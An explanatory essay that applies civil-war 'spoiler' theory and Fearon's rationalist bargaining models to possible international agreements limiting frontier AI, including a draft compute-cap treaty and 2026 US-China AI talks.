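# Spoilers and defection in international agreements on frontier AI

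## What a spoiler is, and what a frontier AI agreement would ask

A spoiler is an actor that works to undermine an agreement because it sees the agreement as a threat to its power, worldview or interests. The term comes from the study of civil wars, where it describes leaders and armed factions that wreck peace settlements. An international agreement to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, could also face spoilers, since it would require governments and companies to give up something many of them badly want. As of early December 2026, no such binding agreement appears to be in force. Claims about AI spoilers are therefore inferences from other fields, draft treaties, and what governments and developers have said and done.

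The political scientist Stephen John Stedman gave the word "spoiler" its technical meaning in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997), which defined spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace "threatens their power, worldview, and interests" and who use violence to undermine it. In 1992, the Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi refused to accept the result of a UN-monitored election and took the country back to war, and about 300,000 people died (Stedman 2000, the book version of the paper). In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened to return to war, but it eventually disarmed, accepted losing an election and entered parliament.

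Stedman's statement that "peace processes create spoilers" is both a definition and a causal claim. By his definition, rebels, bandits and armies can be spoilers only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact or signed a comprehensive peace agreement. The causal claim is that settlements have losers. Factions rarely all see peace as beneficial, and even more rarely come to see it that way at the same time. A settlement gives those whose war aims go unmet something specific to attack. On this usage, a company that lobbies against a treaty nobody has signed is an opponent of the treaty but not yet a spoiler.

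The condition of violence fits AI badly. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model could destroy an AI agreement without violence, so from here on "spoiler" covers actors who undermine an agreement by any means. Violence is visible, which gave Stedman a fairly clear way to tell who was a spoiler. The wider definition depends much more on an actor's motive, which outsiders mostly have to guess, and it makes it easier to apply the label to anyone who objects to a deal.

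Spoilers can work from inside or outside an agreement. An inside spoiler signs and signals that it will comply, then fails to carry out key obligations. The Khmer Rouge, for example, signed the Paris accords on Cambodia but refused to demobilise its soldiers. An inside spoiler tends to rely on stealth, because it has to comply enough to look sincere without weakening its own forces. An outside spoiler was excluded or chose to stay out, and it has less to hide. In Stedman's cases, outside spoilers assassinated moderates, timed massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and looked for allies among conservative army and police officers.

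The drive to spoil an agreement may come from a party's leader or from its followers. If it comes from the leader, a new leader may be enough to change the party's behavior. According to Stedman, a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only when Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith. But in Rwanda, President Juvénal Habyarimana was reluctant to carry out the Arusha Accords, the peace agreement he had signed, partly because he feared that his own followers would attack him. Removing a leader in that position might do nothing or make matters worse.

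Managing spoilers is the job of the custodian, Stedman's term for an international actor that oversees the agreement. It can be an organisation, a single state or a loose group of states, and in the 1990s it was usually the United Nations. Stedman sorts spoilers into limited, greedy and total according to their goals and commitment. He thinks the crucial difference between spoilers who succeed and those who fail is whether the custodian can tell which type it faces and respond coherently. That is a large claim to base on a comparison of several cases, and he calls his findings provisional. He also leaves out how the parties to a settlement might manage spoilers without an outsider in charge, a question that matters a good deal for AI.

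### Free riders, cheats and holdouts

Spoiling is one form of defection, which means breaking, leaving or refusing an agreement's terms for any reason. Many defectors are not spoilers. A free rider wants the agreement to hold but leaves the work to others. For example, a country with no AI industry might welcome the great powers' decision to stop building dangerous systems, but decline to fund inspectors or search the cargo passing through its ports. An ordinary cheat signs but keeps a hidden stock of chips, which gives it an advantage because its rivals have given theirs up. A holdout refuses to sign until the terms improve.

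Free riders, cheats, holdouts and spoilers differ in how they rank three outcomes: an agreement that binds everyone, an agreement that binds everyone except themselves, and no agreement. Free riders and cheats most want an agreement that binds everyone except themselves, and they want it to survive because they benefit from others' compliance. A holdout's ranking depends on the terms offered. A spoiler prefers no agreement to one that binds everyone. Some spoilers would be content with an exemption for themselves, particularly if their rivals were still bound. An actor that thinks limits on AI are wrong in principle would want the agreement gone even if it were exempt.

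These rankings affect which responses are likely to work. A good chance of detection and a stiff penalty may deter a would-be cheat, and better terms should bring in a holdout. Neither approach obviously helps with an actor that sees the agreement's survival as a harm in itself.

Outsiders cannot see the rankings. Stedman observes that parties who sign for tactical reasons want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them against their adversary, so an inside spoiler may behave exactly as a cheat would for years. An inspector who finds an undeclared data centre learns that somebody defected, but little about why. Holdouts make motives even harder to judge, because a party that seems impossible to satisfy may be offered more.

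Commitments can also be transactional or ideological. A transactional commitment is a position that an actor will give up for a large enough reward or to avoid a large enough penalty. Trade bargaining between the United States and China is an example. VOA, in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), reported that Beijing had tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. An ideological commitment is one that an actor holds as part of its identity or beliefs and does not readily exchange for material gain. Stedman points out that even modest goals can be non-negotiable, and that a party can make heavy sacrifices for them. The two labels probably fit positions better than whole actors, because one company can sincerely believe that building advanced AI is good for humanity and also make a great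 deal of money from it.

### What an agreement could require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, has long argued that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), the institute's researchers proposed a draft treaty to prevent this. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They mainly worry that such a system would pursue goals nobody chose and that people could not stop it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Scher and colleagues think it quite likely, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt.

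The central limit is on compute, the computing power used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ceiling is low even by 2025 standards. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would have covered both. People could keep using existing AI systems.

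The parties would need to verify any limit on training, and they would do so by monitoring chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The coalition of member states would track new chips from the factory and locate existing ones, using company reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. No one would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip; sixteen cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could develop tamper-resistant on-chip devices to do some of the monitoring.

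If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen of them need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²². The cap on unmonitored chips would therefore seriously hinder the prohibited runs but hardly hinder those that require approval. For the latter, the coalition would have to rely on developers to report honestly or on someone to inform against them.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so if research continued, developers could train steadily stronger models under a fixed compute ceiling. The proposal would therefore ban work that advances towards superintelligence or could defeat the verification methods, and would check compliance through means that include interviews and whistleblowers. This looks like the hardest part to verify, because thousands of chips need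 a building and a power supply, while someone can keep a forbidden idea in a notebook. It would also intrude most on individuals, since the law would bar them from a line of scientific work.

The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The aim is worldwide membership, with benefits for joining and penalties for staying out, because developers outside the agreement could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years. If those estimates are roughly right, a capable outsider could undo the agreement by continuing to develop AI.

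This arrangement differs from Stedman's, in which the custodian stands outside the conflict, because the two countries in charge of enforcement also have the most frontier AI to give up. If one of them turned out to be an inside spoiler, the other would have no higher authority to call on. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify what the other is doing, but verification can only detect a problem.

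They acknowledge that the agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some new ways to impose authoritarian control. Following Stedman, we can also use these drawbacks to identify roughly who might want the agreement to fail. They think the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but they admit that the political will to do so did not exist.

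### What governments and companies have agreed so far

A year later, the two governments have agreed to much less. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The American name for the talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the two governments are not negotiating over superintelligence in the sense that concerns Scher and colleagues.

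US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com staff, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

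The channel may be the nearest thing to an obligation that a party could break, but its terms are still vague. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian) went further in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, calling for deadlines and some consequence when a country fails to report. Without such terms, it would be hard to show that a party had defected.

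Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks included that understanding, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

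The formal dialogue was separate from the summit. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the dialogue's next session was confirmed for the 27th, evidently of November. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met that day or what came of it. When The Korea Times published *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) on 3 December, the two presidents were due to meet again within days, so the situation may soon change.

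It is unlikely to become anything like the Scher draft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The US and Chinese governments are already arguing over what their unwritten understandings require. When the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips in November, China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

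The United States also has a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported it that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditing and board oversight, which fall far short of a cap on what the companies may train.

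By Stedman's test, there are so far only potential AI spoilers. Somebody could sabotage the incident channel or ignore the White House accord, but neither is a pact to limit frontier AI, the kind of agreement that a committed AI builder would have a reason to wreck. What states, companies and movements now say against such limits is some evidence of how they might behave once a commitment exists, but it is weak evidence in both directions. RENAMO was known as the Khmer Rouge of Africa and ended up in parliament, while the Khmer Rouge itself signed the peace agreement and then refused to disarm.

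## Kinds of spoiler, and whether kind or opportunity decides

Stedman explains the different fates of RENAMO and the Khmer Rouge largely by what each wanted. He distinguishes three types of spoiler. A limited spoiler wants something bounded, such as redress for a grievance, a share of power or basic security for its followers. A total spoiler wants exclusive power, often to remake society radically, and nothing changes its goals. A greedy spoiler's goals expand when it expects little loss or risk from pursuing them, and contract when it expects heavy losses.

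Stedman was arguing against two simpler views of civil war. Some scholars held that factions break agreements only out of fear. They thought warring parties face a commitment problem, in which everyone would gain from a deal but nobody can trust the others to keep it, so outside guarantees should be enough. Stedman objected that even perfect power-sharing institutions are useless if one party does not want to share power. Other scholars held that every faction wants total power, but Stedman pointed out that factions in Colombia, El Salvador, South Africa and elsewhere had accepted compromises and lived with them.

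### The matching rule

Custodians in the 1990s managed spoilers in three broad ways. They gave the spoiler what it wanted (inducement), taught it to follow agreed norms through persuasion, rewards and penalties (socialisation), or punished or disabled it (coercion). Coercion ranges from air strikes to threats to withdraw peacekeepers. It also includes the departing-train strategy, in which the custodian rejects the spoiler's demands as illegitimate and goes ahead with the settlement without it, while protecting the parties and cutting the spoiler's resources.

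Stedman recommends inducement for a limited spoiler, provided the other parties can accept its demands. A greedy spoiler needs long-term socialisation, because inducement alone encourages it to ask for more, while punishment alone ignores its real security needs. For a total spoiler, he recommends force or the departing train. Custodians usually choose the departing train because few are willing to fight.

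Gentler methods can make a total spoiler stronger. Its commitments to peace are tactical, so it will use money, recognition or a seat at the talks to continue the same fight. Threats can also backfire, because total spoilers care little about losses and test whether threats will be carried out. If the custodian then does nothing, the spoiler's reputation at home grows because it has shown that the threat of international force was empty. Threatening to leave is even worse, since a total spoiler would be glad to see the custodian go.

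Much of this follows from the definition, because if nothing can change a party's goals, a bribe cannot. The harder questions are whether such parties exist and whether a custodian can recognise one before it acts.

### Five cases from the 1990s

Stedman compared five attempts to manage a spoiler. He judged each by whether the spoiler came out weaker or stronger relative to its opponents.

| Party | Type, according to Stedman | Main strategy | Result |
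|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Inducement, with socialisation | Success: it accepted defeat in the 1994 election and entered parliament |
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Success: the 1993 election went ahead without it, and the party later split |
| State of Cambodia | Greedy | Inducement | Failure: it lost the election but kept much of its power, and attacked its coalition partner in 1997 |
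| UNITA, Angola | Greedy | Inducement | Failure: it went back to war after losing the 1992 election |
| CDR, Rwanda | Total | Threat to withdraw peacekeepers | Failure: it took part in the 1994 genocide |

In Mozambique, the UN's special representative, Aldo Ajello, had a $15 million fund from Italy to help turn RENAMO into a political party, and he could tie the money to its compliance. RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, also wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy, so the leaders of neighbouring countries overcame their distaste and met him. These rewards kept RENAMO in the process, but they also encouraged it to keep finding new grievances. Ajello's threat to withdraw the UN worked for a while in 1993, but once the UN had spent $800 million, it could not convince RENAMO that it would leave before the election. When RENAMO tried to boycott the vote, Zimbabwe and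 South Africa warned it bluntly that they would not accept any obstruction, and it came back.

Yasushi Akashi, the head of the UN mission in Cambodia, examined the Khmer Rouge's demands. He concluded that one would violate the rights of ethnic Vietnamese civilians and that another would require the UN to replace the country's whole administration, which it could not do. He rejected the demands and sought support from China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's patrons, while the peacekeepers redeployed to protect the election.

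But holding the election without one spoiler left the UN dependent on another, the incumbent government, known as the State of Cambodia, whose police were assaulting and assassinating members of the opposition. Akashi was reluctant to confront it. When its party lost, its leaders alleged fraud and orchestrated riots, and some threatened secession. The UN then accepted a deal that gave them more power than they had won in the election.

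In Angola, the custodians disagreed about what Savimbi wanted. Officials in Washington thought he wanted a better deal and pressed the government to share power with him. American diplomats in Luanda thought he wanted the whole country and called for an ultimatum backed by military force. Stedman sides with the diplomats on strategy because he thinks the offer of power-sharing convinced Savimbi that outsiders would tolerate a return to war. Savimbi resumed negotiations in November 1993, after the government's army had rolled back his gains and the UN had imposed sanctions.

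### Rwanda: pressure on the wrong spoiler

President Habyarimana and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force of mostly Tutsi exiles, signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993, after a three-year war that had killed about 10,000 people. The accords provided for a transitional coalition government and a merged army, in which the RPF would supply half of the officers and 40% of the other troops. The accords would have ended the dominance of a small Hutu elite close to the president.

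Hutu extremists in the army and government had rallied behind the Committee for the Defence of the Revolution (CDR). The United States and France wanted to include the CDR in the settlement. The RPF refused, arguing that the group's belief in ethnic superiority contradicted the spirit of the agreement. So the accords excluded the extremists but included no strategy for dealing with them. The signatories hoped that a strong UN force would deal with them instead. The UN, chastened by its recent experience in Somalia, sent fewer troops than the parties had agreed on and fewer than its commander, General Roméo Dallaire, thought necessary.

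In October 1993, Tutsi officers in neighbouring Burundi attempted a coup, and between 50,000 and 100,000 people died in the violence that followed, including the country's elected Hutu president. Rwandan extremists began to call publicly for the extermination of the Tutsi. On 11 January 1994, Dallaire cabled UN headquarters with a government defector's warning about militias trained to carry out a genocide, lists of moderate Hutu to assassinate, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. Headquarters ignored his request for better equipment. When he asked to search for hidden weapons independently, it told him to involve the local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

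Meanwhile Habyarimana kept putting off the coalition government. He may have been an extremist playing for time, or a pragmatist who feared for his life if he went ahead. The faction that the defector described included members of his own Presidential Guard, several close advisers and his wife. US officials saw no split between him and the extremists, and they assumed that if he went ahead, his followers would too. In late March the UN, at American urging, threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the parties carried out the accords. The Security Council repeated the warning on 5 April.

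On 6 April Habyarimana gave way and agreed to install the coalition government. Assassins killed him that night as he returned to Kigali, the capital. The Presidential Guard and the CDR immediately murdered almost all moderate Hutu politicians, and the Guard killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. The militias of both groups began killing Tutsi across the country. More than 800,000 people died in less than three months. The UN reduced its force, and UN and American officials spent the next two months pressing both the Presidential Guard and the RPF to stop fighting and resume talks.

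According to Stedman, the custodians misdiagnosed the situation in three ways. They saw one spoiler when there were two. They misjudged Habyarimana, whom Stedman considers a limited spoiler. And they assumed that the leader was the problem, rather than people he did not control. The threat to leave swayed Habyarimana, who was frightened, but the CDR took it as a sign that the outside world was not committed to the accords.

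It is less clear how much difference the threat itself made. The militias and the lists already existed in January, so a threat made in March cannot have created the plan. At most, it made the extremists more confident or affected their timing. Historians also still dispute who killed Habyarimana. But threatening to withdraw was clearly a poor way to deter people who, if the defector was right, were already planning to drive the UN out.

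### What five cases can show

The five cases test little of Stedman's rule for matching strategy to spoiler type. Inducement worked on one limited spoiler, with help from socialisation and a warning from neighbouring countries. The departing-train strategy worked on one total spoiler. Nobody tried sustained socialisation on a greedy spoiler, so Stedman's advice to use it rests on the failure of inducement in Angola and Cambodia. None of the five cases includes an attempt to defeat a spoiler by force.

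The cases are also alike in ways that limit how far their lessons apply elsewhere. They all took place after the Cold War, and the UN was the main custodian in each. They are not independent either. Some UN staff worked on more than one, and Mozambique's neighbours discussed what to do if Dhlakama rejected the election because they had seen Savimbi do so.

Stedman's classifications are open to doubt. He says he based them on evidence of intentions at the time, but he already knew how each case had turned out. He classes Savimbi as greedy, yet describes him as seeing the conflict in all-or-nothing terms and believing he had the right to rule all of Angola, which sounds like a total spoiler. If Stedman had trouble placing Savimbi with several years of hindsight, an official in the middle of a crisis could easily misclassify a spoiler.

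Still, Rwanda is good evidence for the narrower claim that the same threat can have opposite effects on two parties to a conflict, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

### Whether opportunity makes the spoiler

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major rejected the idea of fixed types in *The Perils of Profiling* (*International Security*, winter 2006/07). According to Pearlman's summary in *Spoiling Inside and Out* (2009), they hold that spoilers emerge when shifts in the distribution of power create opportunities for them. *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, a student paper published by E-International Relations, quotes them as writing that "the kinds of outcomes that are possible determine the type of spoiler". How far a party goes depends on how likely it thinks it is to change the situation by acting alone, and on how much risk it will accept. Any party might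 turn greedy if the opportunity is good enough.

Greenhill and Major's argument explains the contrast between Angola and Mozambique about as well as Stedman's does. In Angola, Savimbi had diamond mines, foreign suppliers and an intact army, while in Mozambique Dhlakama had a few thousand troops in reserve and no independent income. Stedman concedes that inducement might have worked on Savimbi if he had been militarily weak in October 1992 and outsiders had controlled all the rewards, which is very close to what Greenhill and Major argue.

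The two accounts overlap in other ways. Stedman's greedy spoiler responds to opportunity, and Greenhill and Major allow for a party's willingness to take risks, which looks like a trait of the party or its leader. The remaining dispute is whether some parties would keep to a deal even when they could profitably break it, and whether others would attack it even when they had little chance of winning.

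According to E-International Relations, Marie-Joëlle Zahar, a political scientist at the University of Montreal, argues that a group might move between categories because what it stands to lose depends on whether it is inside or outside the agreement. An insider that returns to war suffers the losses of war and gives up the benefits of peace, so it may comply until it comes to see the agreement as a threat to its aims. For an outsider, joining may mean disarming and surrendering territory or income, which could endanger its survival. Her example is the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), whose leader, Yasser Arafat, changed his behaviour so often between 1993 and 2001 that observers struggled to say whether he was a greedy or a total spoiler.

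Pearlman thinks that both Stedman and Greenhill and Major focus too much on the opposing side in a conflict. Factions also negotiate or spoil to gain power over rivals on their own side. When the United States and the Soviet Union organised a peace conference in Geneva in December 1973, the PLO's largest faction, Fatah, began to seek a place at the talks, while smaller factions carried out attacks to undermine them. Pearlman argues that the factions were fighting at least partly over who would speak for the Palestinians. Diplomacy brings recognition and resources to whoever gets invited, usually the dominant faction, and the others have reason to fear being left behind. A faction's position did not fully determine its behaviour, however, since the first Palestinian group to endorse an interim settlement was one of the smaller ones, the Democratic Front for the Liberation of Palestine.

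Newman and Richmond (2006) warn in *Challenges to peacebuilding* that calling a party a spoiler may serve the interests of outside powers or continue the conflict by other means. Sponsors of peace settlements generally expect the settlements to produce democracy, free markets and human rights protections, and they tend to treat anyone who obstructs these goals as a spoiler, even though a settlement may be unfair to some of the parties. Some of the book's contributors thought that spoilers were easy to identify by their stance against a peace process, while others thought the term mostly reflected the bias of third parties.

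An AI agreement designed by the United States and China would raise the same difficulty. A country that objected to being kept permanently behind them might have a reasonable complaint, and the two governments would find it convenient to call that country a spoiler. But refusing to judge can also do harm. In Rwanda, the UN and the governments involved never agreed on a clear message of disapproval to people openly threatening genocide. In both of Stedman's successful cases, the custodians took a stand on whose demands were legitimate.

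Stedman's rule is that there are no spoilers before there is an agreement. A custodian therefore judges a party's type by its conduct and demands under that agreement, which partly answers the charge that Stedman profiles factions in advance by their reputations. But the diagnosis comes late, after the parties have begun to disarm or, in the case of AI, to give up their chips.

Statistics have not settled the dispute. Of 38 peace accords signed between 1988 and 1998, 31 failed to last more than three years, according to a count that Pearlman cites. Newman and Richmond cite an estimate that roughly half of countries emerging from war relapse into violence within five years. The first figure is for accords and the second is for countries, and neither separates failures caused by fixed goals from failures caused by opportunity. Findley's doctoral thesis, *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils*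 (2007), traced the incentive to spoil to capability and opportunity at three stages of a peace process. He drew his hypotheses from an agent-based model, a computer simulation of interacting parties, which can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not whether those assumptions are true of real wars.

A fair test would have to measure what parties wanted separately from what they did. Researchers can measure the opportunity account's variables, such as troop numbers and diamond revenue, much more easily than intentions, and a statistical comparison might favour that account for this reason alone.

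### The problem of diagnosis

If a spoiler's type does matter, the custodian has to identify it while knowing very little. Stedman lists six things the custodian may be unsure of: the party's goal, the intent behind a particular violation, the strength of the party's commitment, how far the leader controls the followers, whether the party is united, and how everyone will react to what the custodian does next. For example, a party that hides weapons may fear its enemy, want a better deal, or be preparing to overturn the agreement.

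Observers disagreed about the Khmer Rouge's intentions. Soon after it signed the Paris accords, its spokesman, Khieu Samphan, tried to open an office in Phnom Penh, and rioters instigated by the State of Cambodia attacked him. Some observers concluded that the Khmer Rouge had been ready to comply but was frightened off. Others believed it had a moderate wing that wanted peace and a hardline wing that did not. Interviews with the group's senior officials and ordinary soldiers suggested instead that it supported the peace process only as long as the process seemed likely to return it to power.

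When both parties break an agreement, each can blame the other. The State of Cambodia and the Khmer Rouge both said that complying would leave them vulnerable. Stedman warns that such an excuse can be true and still hide a party's earlier decision to subvert the agreement. This could be a serious problem between the United States and China, since each would have real reasons to distrust the other, and an inspector could not treat the excuse alone as evidence of bad faith.

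Custodians also have biases that lead them to misjudge spoilers. UN representatives tend to assume that parties sign in good faith, so they play down violations. Mediators who have spent months on an agreement want to believe that a spoiler's behaviour is negotiable, partly because their own role depends on it. In Angola, the United States had armed Savimbi for years and he had influential friends in Washington, so when he went back to war, American officials were inclined to believe his version of events. A government with close ties to its leading AI companies might be similarly slow to suspect them.

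The parties have reasons to mislead. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that appearing irrational can help a negotiator. If a negotiator seems indifferent to threats and losses, the other side may decide that it has to make the concessions itself. A limited or greedy party may therefore pose as a fanatic to win larger concessions. Experiments on sacred values, which people refuse to exchange for material goods, suggest that some refusals are sincere, but a custodian cannot easily tell which ones.

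A total spoiler inside an agreement, by contrast, often has an incentive to look moderate and talk about its grievances. How extreme a party sounds may therefore be a poor guide to whether it is open to a deal. This is one reason to give more weight to how a party responds to a concession than to what it said beforehand. A party that makes a new demand after each concession is probably not a limited spoiler, although RENAMO did much the same and Stedman still classes it as limited.

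If custodians follow Stedman's rule of making concessions to limited spoilers and going ahead without total ones, a party that poses too convincingly as a total spoiler may lose the concessions it wanted. Stedman notes that a limited spoiler that keeps obstructing may persuade its opponent that no concession will ever be enough. The opponent could then give up on a bargain that was available.

### When a party's power suddenly rises

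Angola shows how an agreement can itself shift power. During the transition to elections, UNITA's army stayed disciplined while desertion and drunkenness spread through the government's forces, and substantially more government troops than UNITA soldiers demobilised. Savimbi's generals told him they could take the country in a surprise attack, and he passed this on to officials in Washington in August 1992, two months before he rejected the election result. Stedman could explain this as a greedy spoiler's goals expanding, while Greenhill and Major could argue that almost anyone in Savimbi's position would have been tempted.

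The two accounts would differ more in their predictions about a state or firm that suddenly took the lead in AI. Suppose it had signed an agreement to limit frontier AI, and then a research breakthrough or a hidden stock of chips gave it the means to pull far ahead of everyone else. On Stedman's account, a limited party that had joined because it feared a race would have no new reason to leave, as long as the agreement still protected it. A greedy party would demand better terms or start to cheat. A total spoiler, which had never meant to comply, would see an opportunity to defect. On Greenhill and Major's account, the party's original motives would matter much less. Even a sincere signatory would be tempted to defect once it thought it could win alone, and the temptation would grow with its lead.

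Pearlman's argument also raises the question of who within the country had gained the power. A government that negotiated the agreement might still value the standing it brings, while a company or military agency with a new capability might use it to challenge the government's right to decide. Applying her theory here stretches it, because it concerns movements without a settled system of representation. It would fit a loose group of developers better than a state with firm control over its companies.

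The accounts also imply different precautions. If opportunity matters most, the parties should monitor each other's capabilities however friendly their relations are, and try to make a sudden lead less useful. If type matters most, they should worry more about a lead by some parties than by others, which requires judging motives, something custodians often got wrong in the 1990s. Measuring capability would also be hard. UN monitors in Angola could count the soldiers who had not demobilised, but an inspector might have no comparable way to notice that a laboratory had found a much better method of training its models.

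## Why an actor refuses terms that would pay it to accept

Whether a party spoils an agreement because of what it wants or because it sees an opening, it is puzzling that no offer persuades it to stop. Conflict causes losses on both sides, so there should be terms that a would-be spoiler prefers to a fight. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, raised the same puzzle about wars between states. He argued that an explanation must show not only that a state expected to gain from fighting, but also what kept the two sides from finding a deal they both preferred.

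His example is two states dividing $100. War would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the stake, both prefer war less than any deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the sum of the two costs, so a more costly war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

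This looks encouraging for AI. If two governments both thought a race to build superintelligence would be ruinous, there should be many agreements they would prefer to racing.

The result assumes that leaders are not risk-seeking, meaning that they like a guaranteed half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon doubts that many heads of state have been risk-seeking, though he allows that Hitler may have been. The assumption may be less safe for the founders of AI companies, some of whom have built their careers on ventures that were unlikely to succeed.

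Bargaining can also fail because each side knows things the other does not and has reasons to mislead the other. If both states in the example are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. Talking may not help. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians thought. But the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. A laboratory with a secret, much better training method would have the same difficulty in a negotiation over AI.

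*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is a bit like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's framework is better at ruling out bad explanations than at predicting who will refuse a deal.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

The commitment problem can prevent a deal even when both parties have the same information. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise not to take a safe shot later. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often deter cheating by threatening to punish it the next time, but that threat doesn't work here because the victim would be dead.

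States are in the gunslingers' position if striking first raises the chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, since the European powers of July 1914 had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. An AI agreement would come closer to the gunslingers' case if one successful violation could give the violator a permanent lead.

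Commitment problems also arise when one side is gaining power. In an example of Fearon's model with made-up numbers, two states dispute something worth 1 a year to whoever controls all of it. Both discount the future by 10% a year, so controlling all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, at a cost of 2, so war is worth 5 to it. From next year, its chance of winning falls to 30%.

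Both states would prefer a permanent 60–40 split to war. The declining state would keep 60%, which is worth 6 to it, and the rising state would do better with 40% than with a 30% chance of victory now. But both know that next year the rising state will be strong enough to demand 90%. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, the declining state gets only 1.9 by acquiescing, so it attacks.

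Neither state has misjudged the other, and both would rather avoid the costs of war. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it.

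A third version arises when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the two countries went to war. One of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Similarly, a state that shuts down its chips loses some of its ability to resist the next demand. Fearon adds that the problem arises only when the smallest possible transfer shifts the balance abruptly. The parties could therefore give up chips in small steps if chips confer power gradually, but this might not be safe if AI becomes decisive at some threshold.

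An actor with these worries may reject a generous offer because it expects the payments to stop once it has dismantled its data centres, rather than for ideological reasons.

### Stakes that people will not divide

Some stakes may not allow a compromise. Fearon accepts that this could in theory cause a war between rational states, but he finds it a less convincing explanation than private information or commitment problems. Most disputes involve several issues, so the parties can usually trade one for another or make a side payment, meaning money, access or another benefit in return for joining or complying. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

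Powell (2006) argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really a commitment problem. This is plausible because a lottery can settle who gets something that can't be split, but only if the loser can be trusted to accept the result.

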